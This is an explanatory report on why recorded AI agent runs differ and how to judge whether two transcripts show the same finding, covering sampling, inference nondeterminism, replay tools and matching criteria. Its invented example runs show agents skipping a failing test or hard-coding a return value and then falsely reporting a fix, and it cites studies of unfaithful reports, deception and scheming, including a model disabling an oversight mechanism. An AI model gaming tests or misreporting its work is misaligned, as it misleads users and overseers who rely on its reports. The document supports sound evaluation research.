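# Comparing recorded runs of AI systems: when two transcripts count as the same finding

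## What is in a recorded run, and why does the same agent behave differently twice?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as opening files, searching a database, sending an email or running a program. Developers commonly record what their agents do, and these records serve as evidence for claims about behaviour, for instance that an agent deletes files without asking or hides a failed test. An agent given the same task twice will usually use different words and often take different actions. Anyone who wants to confirm a reported behaviour, check whether a fix removed it or merge two reports of one problem therefore has to compare records that differ and decide whether the differences matter.

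A run is one execution of a model or agent on a task, from first input to last output. Its transcript records the messages, the tool calls, the results the tools returned and, where available, the model's written reasoning. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a function with named arguments, such as reading the file at a given path. A finding is a claim about a system's behaviour for which someone offers a transcript as evidence.

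### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, describes the usual cycle. A program around the model (the harness, or scaffold) sends it a prompt, and the model returns either a tool call or a final message to the user. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message.

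Suppose the task is to fix a bug that makes one test fail. The model requests `read_file(src/x)`, and the harness appends the file's contents to the prompt. The model then requests an edit, and the harness makes it and reports success. The model requests `run_tests(all)`, receives the output and writes a closing message. Each new query contains everything that came before it, so the input at step ten still includes what happened at step one.

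*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) represents a run in symbols. At step k, the model receives a context Cₖ and generates a response Gₖ, which may include reasoning, text and tool calls. The environment then returns Rₖ. The whole trajectory is C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ … ⊕ Gₖ ⊕ Rₖ, where ⊕ means joining end to end. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists similar contents for each step: internal reasoning, a response or proposed action, the concrete action, and the resulting observation.

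Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, uses a smaller record that holds only the final response and the sequence of tool calls, each with its name and arguments. Omitting tool results loses no information in that experiment, because the simulated tools always return the same output for the same input. With live tools, two runs could have identical records even if one agent had read a passing test report and the other a failing one.

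### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript records what passed between the model and the harness, which leaves out much of what shaped the run, most obviously the model's reasoning. Many hosted models reason before they answer, but their providers return only a summary of that reasoning or nothing at all. Two transcripts can therefore match line by line even though different reasoning led to each action. In long runs, many harnesses also shorten the history when it nears the prompt's length limit, a step called compaction. The model then works from a summary, while the log may still show the full exchange. Bjarnason and colleagues studied only scaffolds without compaction because their measurements assume that the complete history is still in the model's prompt.

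The provider's settings are often hidden too. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) queried several hosted models 200 times each on 1 September 2026. The researchers logged the time, the model name they requested, the name that came back and every parameter they sent, but they recorded the default settings for choosing words as "unknown" because the providers do not disclose them. The name returned for each model stayed the same on all 200 calls, but this doesn't prove that the model itself stayed the same, since a provider can change a model and keep its name.

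An agent can also behave differently because the outside world has changed between runs. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) present a tool that records agent runs for later replay by saving the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. They acknowledge that a tool that reads a clock or a database depends on something its recorded input does not contain. The saved record also shows what a tool returned, but not what else the tool changed while it ran.

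Poor records can make studies hard to reproduce. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a check of 85 conference papers on language models. Of the 18 that used OpenAI models and supplied their materials, five were complete enough to execute, and none of those five fully reproduced its original results. The guidelines now call for researchers to report session traces as well as model versions and settings.

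### Sampling

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each position, it computes a score y for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability of token i as exp(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T), where T is the temperature. If there are two candidate tokens with scores 2 and 1, the software draws the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0.1, it draws the lower-scoring one about once in 22,000 draws. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

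Yagubyan measured agents at T = 1, the default of most providers. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each, and since the simulated tools never varied, all differences had to come from the models and the servers that ran them. Of the first points at which two runs diverged, 60% fell within the first two steps. (Final messages almost never matched word for word, even where the tool calls did.)

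Many reasoning models do not offer temperature zero, the apparent remedy for variation between runs. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models on an economics exam, quotes Microsoft's documentation, which lists temperature as unsupported for reasoning models, and DeepSeek's, which states that its reasoning model accepts the setting without effect. Two identical requests to DeepSeek R1 at a nominal temperature of zero gave the same correct answer through different derivations. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature parameter when researchers accessed the model through Amazon Bedrock.

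Even where lowering the temperature makes runs more consistent, it can change the behaviour under study. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests to check the fixes. In the same scaffold, the model solved 31.4% of the issues at T = 1 and 20.4% at T = 0. At least with this model, a tester who lowers the temperature to get more consistent transcripts is testing a noticeably worse agent than the one people would deploy.

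### Variation that remains at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but on shared servers it often doesn't. The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions affects the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that the routines that compute a model's output normally add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on which parallel processor finishes first, and that the same batch of requests gives the same result down to the last bit. This contradicts a common explanation, that processors finish in a random order and so add in a random order.

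A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with traffic. The routines that compute token scores split their long sums differently for different batch sizes. This changes the order of addition, and so the last digits of the scores. When two tokens are nearly tied for first place, that is enough to swap them. A transcript of a single run doesn't list the other users' requests, so nobody can reconstruct this cause from it.

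Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts. They were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". After the engineers substituted routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The repeatable software was slower. A separate benchmark on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) applied the same approach to SGLang, a widely used serving program. Users of commercial services cannot install these routines, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, quotes a warning in Anthropic's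 documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero.

*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents built on two small open models, tested the traffic explanation under more controlled conditions. On a local machine that handled one request at a time, 20 identical greedy calls always produced the same text. When the machine was handling other requests at the same time, the outputs differed in four of twelve test conditions. Similarly, Atil and colleagues had got fully repeatable output when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also change a model's responses.

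How much this matters depends heavily on the task. In Atil and colleagues' main experiment, five hosted models answered multiple-choice questions ten times each with temperature zero and a fixed seed, and accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. On college mathematics, GPT-4o never produced the same text all ten times for any question, though it picked the same answer all ten times for half of them. Those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) tested a more recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and found it perfectly repeatable on one set of coding prompts. On another prompt it produced six distinct outputs in 50 runs, but all six were equal on the property the researchers were counting. In the same study, 49 of 50 runs of a locally served model, RNJ-1, were identical, but the first run was more than twice as long and kept all 73 of the embedded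 tests, while the others kept 34. A developer who had recorded only that first run could not have known it was unrepresentative.

### Silent updates

The provider may replace the model in the time between two runs, and no setting can prevent this. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, lower costs and infrastructure changes as ordinary reasons, and notes that users often receive no notice. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 model endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer a model) every hour for more than four months. Each query requested a single token and the probabilities behind it, and the researchers flagged a change when those probabilities shifted far outside their normal variation. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15% of those they monitored.

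These changes are only suspected, because a shift in probabilities does not reveal what the provider did. Even a statistically clear change may not affect how an agent behaves. Still, suspected changes are frequent enough that if a behaviour fails to reappear after some months, the reason may be that the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) concludes that the model described in a published evaluation may not be the one customers now use.

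### Tools and the outside world

An agent's tools can return different results from one run to the next because web pages and database rows change. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) point out in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that no fix to the model's arithmetic removes this variation. An agent can also change the conditions for its own next run. If it marks the failing test to be skipped and nobody restores the repository, the second run has no failing test to fix. Careful experimenters reset what they can. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that build web applications, every browser test starts in a fresh session so that nothing carries over from the previous test.

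Parallel tool calls can make a run depend on timing. Some models request several calls in one step, and the results come back in whatever order the tools finish. A harness that appends each result on arrival will build a different prompt when that order changes, even if every call and result is the same. Sorting the results into the order of the requests fixes this, but it doesn't help when two parallel calls write to the same file. Recording tools can also miss concurrent calls entirely, and Chawla and Koul list them among the things that Chronicle does not capture. Measurements have concentrated on models and their servers, and there seem to be no figures comparable to those above for the effects of changing data or arrival order.

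### How an early difference spreads

A difference from any of these causes spreads in the same way. The model computes every token from the full text before it, so once two runs differ by one token, they have different inputs for the rest of the run. In an agent, the difference can also have effects outside the text, because a different phrase can lead to a different tool call. That call returns a different result, which becomes part of every later prompt.

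Bjarnason and colleagues followed one such split in detail. The model Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, had to add a method to a component of the web framework Django. Two runs shared their first 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one went on to "search for the Paginator class" and the other to "check the Django source code". The first run then searched only the file it assumed was right, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the correct place and solved the task. Two runs are not enough to establish that the choice of verb caused the failure, which would take many continuations from each side of the split. The evidence that runs split early is much stronger, because the study collected 60,000 runs. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference between two runs came at token 5 at the normal temperature and at token 56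 at temperature zero (greedy decoding).

Many splits between runs don't change the result, as the six equivalent outputs of Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest. Aggregate scores can also vary little between runs. Over three repetitions of *EvoWeb*, Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, although three repetitions allow only a rough estimate. A stable score is weak evidence of what happened in any one transcript, because an agent can reach the same grade in different ways.

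### Four runs of one task

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. An agent receives the task from above, to fix a bug that makes one test fail, and four runs leave these records:

| Run | Tool calls, in order | Final message |
|---|---|---|
| A | `read_file(src/x)`, `edit_file(tests/x, "@skip")`, `run_tests(all)` | "The bug is fixed and all tests pass." |
| B | `run_tests(all)`, `read_file(src/x)`, `edit_file(tests/x, "@skip('flaky')")`, `run_tests(all)` | "All tests pass now; the issue is resolved." |
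| C | `read_file(src/x)`, `edit_file(tests/x, "@skip")`, `run_tests(all)` | "I skipped the failing test. The bug is still there." |
| D | `read_file(src/x)`, `edit_file(src/x, "return 42")`, `run_tests(all)` | "Fixed, the suite is green." |

The marker `@skip` makes the test program skip a test, and "flaky" is programmers' slang for a test that sometimes fails for no good reason. In run D, the agent leaves the test unchanged and edits the program being tested so that it returns a fixed number.

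Which of these runs show the same behaviour depends on what is compared. The agent makes the same calls in A and C, but in its closing message it claims a repair in A and admits in C that there was none. The calls in A and B don't match exactly, yet the closing messages make nearly the same claim in different words. D ends with that claim too, but after an edit to a different file. It is also unclear whether the word "flaky" in run B is a detail of phrasing or a second untrue statement.

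## What must two runs share to count as the same finding?

Two runs could count as the same finding if they have the same text, actions, end state or cause, or if the same claim is true of both. These five criteria group runs A, B, C and D differently because each leaves out some aspect of a run.

| What the runs must share | Runs that match | What the criterion ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Text | None | That different words can report the same thing |
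| Actions | A and C | What the agent told the user |
| End state | A and C, and also B if the wording of the skip marker doesn't matter | How the agent got there and what it told the user |
| A claim true of both | Depends on the claim | Everything the claim doesn't mention |
| Cause | Unknown from the transcripts | How alike the runs look |

Requiring the text to match is usually too strict, since agents rarely repeat a closing message word for word. It can also be too lenient, because two agents can both write "All tests pass" when one has repaired the program and the other has skipped the test.

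Whether the actions in two runs match depends on how much of each call the comparison covers. Yagubyan separates the names of the tools from their arguments. By names alone, A, C and D match, because in each run the agent reads a file, edits a file and runs the tests. Only an argument, the path of the edited file, sets D apart. In Yagubyan's experiment, differences in arguments seemed mostly harmless. Combinations of model and task with more consistent tool sequences succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the less consistent ones, while the consistency of the arguments didn't predict success. But those were office tasks such as scheduling meetings, where two versions of a search query often do the same job. In the example here, the file path distinguishes switching off a test from rigging the program to pass it.

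A comparison of end states misses anything that leaves no mark on the state, such as an agent reading a private file along the way. Two runs can also end in the same state because both failed. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, had a model judge whether pairs of runs reached the same task-relevant outcome, whether or not that outcome was correct. Agreement between runs was often a good sign that the task had succeeded. On a set of telecom support tasks, however, GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 11% of the time, so the judge was mostly comparing failures with failures, and agreement pointed towards failure instead. (That result rests on only 12 successful runs.)

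Cause is the hardest criterion to apply. Programmers often count two failures as one bug if one fix removes both, but nobody can try a fix on a transcript. Cause also depends on the agent's own assessment of what happened. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that judges that a safety check failed but reports that it passed. Another agent might misread the check and send the same report in good faith. The two transcripts could look identical, particularly if the provider withholds the model's reasoning.

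### The grouping depends on the claim

The fixed number in run D leaves the bug in place wherever the right answer isn't 42, so the closing message there is as false as the ones in A and B. Four claims about the runs come out as follows:

| Claim about the agent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It left the bug in place | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It switched off the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
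| It said the bug was fixed when it was not | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| It switched off the test and hid it | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Whether A and D count as the same finding depends on the claim under investigation. They do for someone investigating false reports of repair, but not for someone investigating tampering with tests.

A claim can determine whether two runs count as the same finding only if people can apply it consistently. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, turns several claims into fixed text-matching rules. One property, "green, then claimed", holds if the agent's last test run passed and the agent then claimed success without hedging. Runs A, B and D would have this property, but so would an honest run in which the agent repaired the bug, so anyone looking for false claims would also need to check the program itself.

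The same study also shows that even a written rule can leave room for interpretation. When the researchers compared their results with an independent re-implementation of the rules, the two versions nearly agreed on how often agents ran tests (99.7% and 100% of requests) but differed more on "green, then claimed" (61.3% and 56.3%).

### Should a comparison cover actions or words?

Docker's developers think only tool calls should count. Their documentation for *replay* (2026), a package in the company's agent software, describes a program that compares the tool calls in two recorded sessions turn by turn and stops at the first difference. The program keeps the agent's text for display but never compares it. The developers reason that the agent changed the world through its tool calls, and that wording varies too much between runs for comparing it to be useful.

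This is a sensible design for the package's stated purpose of finding out why a task that worked yesterday doesn't work today. Bouchard and Chauhan's results give it some support. They tested how well agreement between runs predicts success, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing actions scored 0.705 on average, and comparing closing messages scored 0.603. The gap probably overstates the advantage of actions somewhat, because the average for actions uses the best of four methods in each setting, while only one method was tested for messages.

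The program would still report no difference between the dishonest run A and the honest run C. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such differences are common. The researchers checked 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, or 37%. That figure includes reports whose claims went further than the evidence allowed, so it is not a rate of lying. In one case from their wider collection, an agent added code to set up missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. But the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to execute, and the user got the same errors again.

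Words alone are no better, since someone has to check them against what happened. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its final program produced the required reports on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A reader of the closing message could not have known this. Agents can also mislead through their actions. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, and found agents guessing results and fabricating files without telling the user.

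Docker's criterion works for claims about what an agent did. A claim that an agent misreported its work is about how its message relates to the facts, so a comparison needs both. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, records what a coding agent changed on disk separately from what it said, and scores one against the other.

### The three parts of a finding

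Two people can agree on every line of a transcript and still disagree about whether a finding has come up again, usually because the original report left something out. A complete finding includes the behaviour, the conditions under which it appears, and how often it appears (once, at some rate, or always). A complete version of the example would be: "When asked to fix a bug, in a harness that lets it edit test files, the agent switched off the failing test and told the user that the bug was fixed, in two runs out of four."

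If the report had said only that "the agent cheats on tests", two reviewers could interpret "cheats" differently and disagree about run C. One might say that the behaviour has returned because the agent skipped the test, and the other that it hasn't because the agent admitted skipping it. Words such as "deceived" are ambiguous in the same way. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents, defines deception as goal-directed, so an honest mistake would count as a false statement but not as deception. Timing can also matter, because an agent may correct an early misleading statement before its final report, as *AgentDecept* (2026) points out. A reviewer who reads only final reports would then miss a problem that someone reading every message would find.

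A run's conditions include the harness, the prompt and the tools as well as the model. In one of Parikh's tests, a user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's own harness, Gemini CLI, and in all six in OpenCode, another harness. With only six replies per harness, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time even if the harness made no difference. Parikh's evidence on wording is stronger. Across 45 models, agreement with the user was 25 percentage points higher on average when a question ended in "maybe?" instead of "right?", so a colleague who retypes a prompt from memory may well be testing a different condition.

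An average over several conditions can hide differences between them. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) imagine two models in *The Evaluation Differential*. One always shows a behaviour in tests and never in ordinary use, while the other shows it half the time in both settings. If half the runs come from each setting, both models average 50%.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming by AI systems (the covert pursuit of goals their developers don't want) with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Trainers had watched a chimpanzee called Nim make signs and believed that he was using language. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed the videos and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Everyone could agree on which signs Nim had made, but signing when prompted is a different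 finding from signing unprompted. The paper similarly criticises an experiment in which researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then reported that it was sometimes willing to disable an oversight mechanism. If a summary leaves out the instruction, readers will take the result as evidence of what the model tends to do on its own.

Disputes about how many runs are enough often come from confusing whether an agent can do something with how often it does it. One clear transcript is enough to establish that an agent did something once. It is weak evidence of how often the agent does it, and failing to see the behavior again in a few runs doesn't refute the original report. Showing that an agent never does something takes far more evidence. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a laboratory that sees no harmful output on AdvBench, a standard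 set of harmful requests, can claim only that the rate of very rare harms is below one in 174.

The quantity a finding reports also affects how well it carries over to new conditions. As Vishwarupe and colleagues explain, a claim that a model did something under the tested conditions stays true whatever happens under other conditions. A claim about a rate becomes less certain, and a claim that a rate stays below a limit can turn out to be false. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, under a limit of 10%. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%.

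### Why "similar enough" doesn't sort runs into groups

Matching runs by a claim has a mathematical advantage over matching them by resemblance. A relation between runs is reflexive if every run matches itself, symmetric if X matching Y means that Y matches X, and transitive if X matches Z whenever X matches Y and Y matches Z. A relation with all three properties sorts any collection of runs into groups, with each run in exactly one group.

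The relation "gives the same yes-or-no answer to this claim" has all three properties. One claim sorts runs into at most two groups, and k claims sort them into at most 2ᵏ. With the claims "it switched off the test" and "it said the bug was fixed when it was not", A and B form one group, and C and D are each alone. The fourth possible group, where both answers are no, would contain an honest repair. Adding another claim can split a group but never merge two.

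"Similar enough" is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. Take a simple measure of similarity, the number of distinct tool calls that two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. Say that two runs match if they score at least 0.7, and compare these three:

- Run E: read the program, repair it, run the tests.
- Run F: read the program, make the same repair, skip the test, run the tests.
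- Run A: read the program, skip the test, run the tests.

Runs E and F share three of four calls and score 0.75, so they match. F and A also match, with the same score. E and A share only two of four calls and score 0.5, so they don't match. If all runs linked by a chain of matches are grouped together, an honest repair is in the same group as a run in which the agent switched off the test and lied about it.

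Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At 0.5, all three runs match one another directly, but another run in which the agent only skips the test and runs the suite would match A (0.67) and not E (0.25). Comparing every run with one reference run avoids chains, but the groups then depend on the choice of reference. If F is the reference, both E and A match it.

This happens with real data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, studied harmful "skills", which are packages of instructions that people install to extend an agent. They linked any two packages that scored at least 0.68 on a mixture of text measures, then counted each connected set as a family. This sorted 7,539 packages into 4,588 families. They flagged 15 families for possible chaining, including the largest, which had 146 members. Those 15 are a larger share of the families that could contain a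 chain than of all 4,588, because 3,219 families had only one member. Chaining is most likely in large groups, which people also tend to investigate first.

Similarity is still a good way to find runs worth comparing. Checking the runs against a stated claim is a safer way to decide whether they show the same thing, though a vague claim such as "hid it" will leave some borderline cases.

### What a wrong match costs

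Matching can go wrong by treating two different findings as one (a false merge) or one finding as two (a false split). Stricter matching generally produces fewer false merges and more false splits, so the right level of strictness depends on which error does more harm.

| Purpose | Result of a false merge | Result of a false split | Usually worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test for a known fault | A false alarm holds up a release | The old fault returns unnoticed | False split |
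| Replication of a published result | A different behaviour counts as confirmation | A sound result looks unconfirmed | False merge |
| Merging of duplicate reports | A separate problem disappears into another report | Someone investigates one problem twice | False merge |
| Attribution of an incident | The wrong cause gets the blame | A recurring fault looks like a one-off | Depends on what follows |

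A regression test checks whether a change has brought back an old fault or broken something that used to work. The table applies when the reference run shows the fault. If the reference is a good run instead, the consequences of the two errors swap. A false merge passes a bad run as good, and a false split raises an alarm over a harmless difference. Two teams that both compare new runs with a reference could therefore need opposite levels of strictness.

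In a replication, a false merge can spread because later researchers will cite the confirmation without reading the transcripts. Loose wording makes false merges easy. If the published claim is that an agent hides skipped tests, run C doesn't confirm it, however closely the tool calls match. A false split can discredit a correct result, but the original researchers have a reason to object.

A false merge does less harm if people can undo it. Yang and colleagues merged statements only when the statements made the same claim about the same state of the work, and they kept a link to every occurrence so that anyone who later doubts a merge can separate the reports. False splits become more of a burden as the number of reports grows, because staff who keep rereading the same problem have less time for others.

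Attribution means finding what caused an incident, for example whether two deleted databases trace back to the same faulty instruction. A false merge may be worse than a false split when the answer decides who pays compensation, but a false split may be worse when it decides whether to withdraw a dangerous tool. Matching transcripts can suggest a common cause but can't prove one, because different faults can lead an agent to the same actions. Wang and colleagues, who group malicious packages into families, likewise say that even identical text doesn't establish that the same person was behind two attacks.

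## What does replaying a recording show, and what needs a fresh run?

Reading two transcripts side by side can't establish what caused a behaviour or how often it occurs. Developers can learn more by repeating a recorded run, but how much more depends on which parts they run afresh.

| Operation | What happens again | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay: every model and tool response comes from the record | Only the harness's own code | Whether that code still handles the recorded responses correctly |
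| Partial replay: some responses come from the record | The parts that the developer chooses to run live | What a change does in the recorded situation |
| Fresh run: the model generates everything again | The agent's whole behaviour | How often the agent does something |

The word "replay" is used loosely. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) uses it for what the table calls a fresh run. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, lists five replay modes, three of which execute nothing. Its "exact" mode only reports whether a run has the fixed settings that an exact repetition would need.

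### Recording a run and matching its requests

A recorder saves whatever crosses certain boundaries. With Chronicle, developers mark the functions they want recorded, and the software numbers the calls to each one, so the model's third call becomes `agent[3]`. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, which sits between the agent and the network and records all the traffic. Developers don't have to mark anything, but agrepl can't capture what never crosses the network. If the tools in run A all work on the developer's own machine, agrepl would record only the exchanges with the model.

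During replay, the software must match each request to its stored response. The simplest method is to return the responses in their original order. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) points out that this fails if an agent makes two harmless lookups in the opposite order, because each lookup then gets the other's answer. The software described in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) instead finds each response by the content of the request. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a text, from the entire model request, including the model's name and the tool definitions. For a tool call, it hashes the tool's name and arguments.

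Matching calls by content alone is not always enough. In run B, the agent calls `run_tests(all)` twice, and presumably gets a failing report before its edit and a passing one after it. Bernstein's *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, the documentation of a program that coordinates agents, describes handling repeated model requests by returning the stored responses in the order they were recorded. This would also work for run B's tests, except that a changed agent that skipped the first test run would get the failing report after its edit. The stand-in tools in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* avoid this by also matching on the simulated state of the session, which here would include whether the edit has happened.

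When a request has no stored response (a miss), Bernstein aborts the replay by default, but developers can choose to log a warning and call the live model instead. With that option, a replay meant to be full can become partial, and people will notice only if they read the warnings. Chronicle stops if the agent makes a recorded call more or fewer times than before. It doesn't detect reordered calls if their counts stay the same, and any call that developers forgot to mark runs live.

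Many misses come from trivial differences. Speedscale's *Improve Mock Match Rate with AI* attributes them mostly to identifiers, timestamps and tracing headers that change on every run. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a recorder that standardises the random identifiers OpenAI gives to tool calls before it looks for a match. agrepl sorts differences in web headers (the technical details sent along with a request) into signal and noise.

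Someone still has to decide what counts as noise. For example, a changed date can usually be ignored in a header but not in a flight booking. Khatchadourian therefore warns against dropping fields merely to improve an agreement score. Speedscale's automated workflow risks doing this because it keeps adding corrections until the projected match rate is as high as it can get.

### What a perfect replay score means

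Mudasiru used agrepl to replay recorded runs 250 times across five workloads and reports a fidelity of 1.0, the highest possible score. The median time per step fell by 98.3%. During replay, the agent's program had no network access and received its responses from the recording. The tool's documentation calls this "a lookup, not a re-execution". The score therefore means that the lookup reproduced the recordings every time. The model was not run, so the replays add no evidence about its behaviour beyond what the original recordings contain.

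For this guarantee to hold, *Repair or Resample?* (2026) requires the same code and settings, a complete record of every response and scheduling decision that affects the run, and a check that each request matches the recorded one before the software returns its stored response. The program's own steps must also be repeatable. An agent that inserts the current time into its prompt would not meet this condition unless the recorder had saved the time too. *Proof of Execution* (2026) adds that a faithful replay is consistent with the recorded context but does not show whether the outside world is still the same.

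Full replay is useful for finding faults in the harness, such as a parser that crashes on a particular response, and for sending a colleague an exact copy of a problem. It is easy to ask too much of it. Docker suggests recording one conversation with an expensive model and then trying a hundred versions of the agent's configuration against it. That can't show how the model would respond to new instructions. A strict match would reject the changed request, and a loose one would return the model's answer to the old instructions. (Docker does advise developers to make a new recording when the instructions change significantly.)

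Khatchadourian's experiments show how much variation a full replay hides. Claude Sonnet 4 handled each of 50 invented data problems in three fresh runs. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. A full replay of any of these runs would have repeated both the decision and the tool calls every time. The 84% may be too high, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't read a decision in the model's answer, and the logs don't show how often this happened.

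### Testing a fix against a recorded failure

Chronicle's main use is partial replay. In Chawla and Koul's version, called cut-point replay, developers choose which calls come from the record and which run live with new code. They tested it on six recorded failures. In one, an agent should have sold about $1,000 worth of shares, but the trading tool treated the dollar amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000.

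To test a repair, Chronicle replays the model's recorded order and runs the new version of the tool on it. In all six cases, the tests failed on the faulty tool and passed on both the repaired tool and a harmless edit. A baseline that took every response from the recording failed all three versions, including the correct repair, because the tool's code never ran.

The researchers then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as altering a comparison or a constant. Chronicle's tests detected 51 of them and the baseline detected none. Of the 141 undetected changes, 110 had no effect that any test built from these recordings could have caught. The other 31 affected parts of the output that the tests exclude by design, and none let the recorded unsafe action through. The tests therefore caught 62% of the changes that affected the recorded case (51 of 82), but they don't check other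 cases. For example, if someone raised a limit on sales from $10,000 to $100,000, the tool would still block the recorded $190,000 sale and pass the test.

Full replay of the six failures also gave identical results in all 20 repetitions. That was almost certain, since Chawla and Koul had replaced the models with simple programs that always give the same answer, as they acknowledge. They also wrote the failures, repairs and tests together, and each agent takes only three steps. The experiment supports using cut-point replay to check that a guard blocks a known bad request. It does not show how often a real model would make that request, or what the model would try after the guard refused.

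### Comparing a changed run with a reproduced run

Partial replay can also test what caused a behaviour. The developer restarts a run from a chosen point, changes one thing and checks whether the outcome differs. But restarting can itself change the outcome, for example because a tool now returns newer data. ZenML's *Replay and improve*, the documentation for a replay tool, therefore recommends making two new runs from the same point, one with the change and one without. The developer should compare the changed run with the unchanged one rather than with the original. If the unchanged run doesn't match the original, the developer should find out why before drawing any conclusion.

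When a live model generates the responses, a sound comparison needs several runs on each side. ZenML claims that once the reproduced run matches, any remaining difference is due to the change, but that is too strong here. If an unchanged agent makes the same decision in 80% of runs, a change with no effect would still appear to alter that decision in 20% of runs, even after a successful reproduction.

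Suppose the test program in Run A reported "11 tests passed" and didn't mention the skipped test. This omission may have led the agent to claim that the bug was fixed. To check, a developer can keep everything up to and including the report and generate the closing message 20 times, then change the report to "11 tests passed, 1 skipped" and generate 20 more. If the false claim appears in 16 of the first 20 messages and only 4 of the second 20, the report's wording had a large effect. If it appears about equally often in both sets, the developer should look for another cause.

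This experiment can't explain why the agent skipped the test, because the agent did so before it saw the report. To investigate that, the developer would have to change what `read_file` returned and run both the model and the tools live from there, because the recorded test report would no longer be accurate if the agent now repaired the program.

Not every replay tool can test how an agent would respond to a different tool result. Dreadnode provides commands that replace a tool result with "Error: file not found" and generate the next response five times. ZenML's tool can't yet override a single tool result. *NovaFabric* has an experimental mode that accepts a substitute result but changes only the saved output, so the substitute never reaches the running agent. A developer who overlooked this would wrongly conclude that the tool result made no difference.

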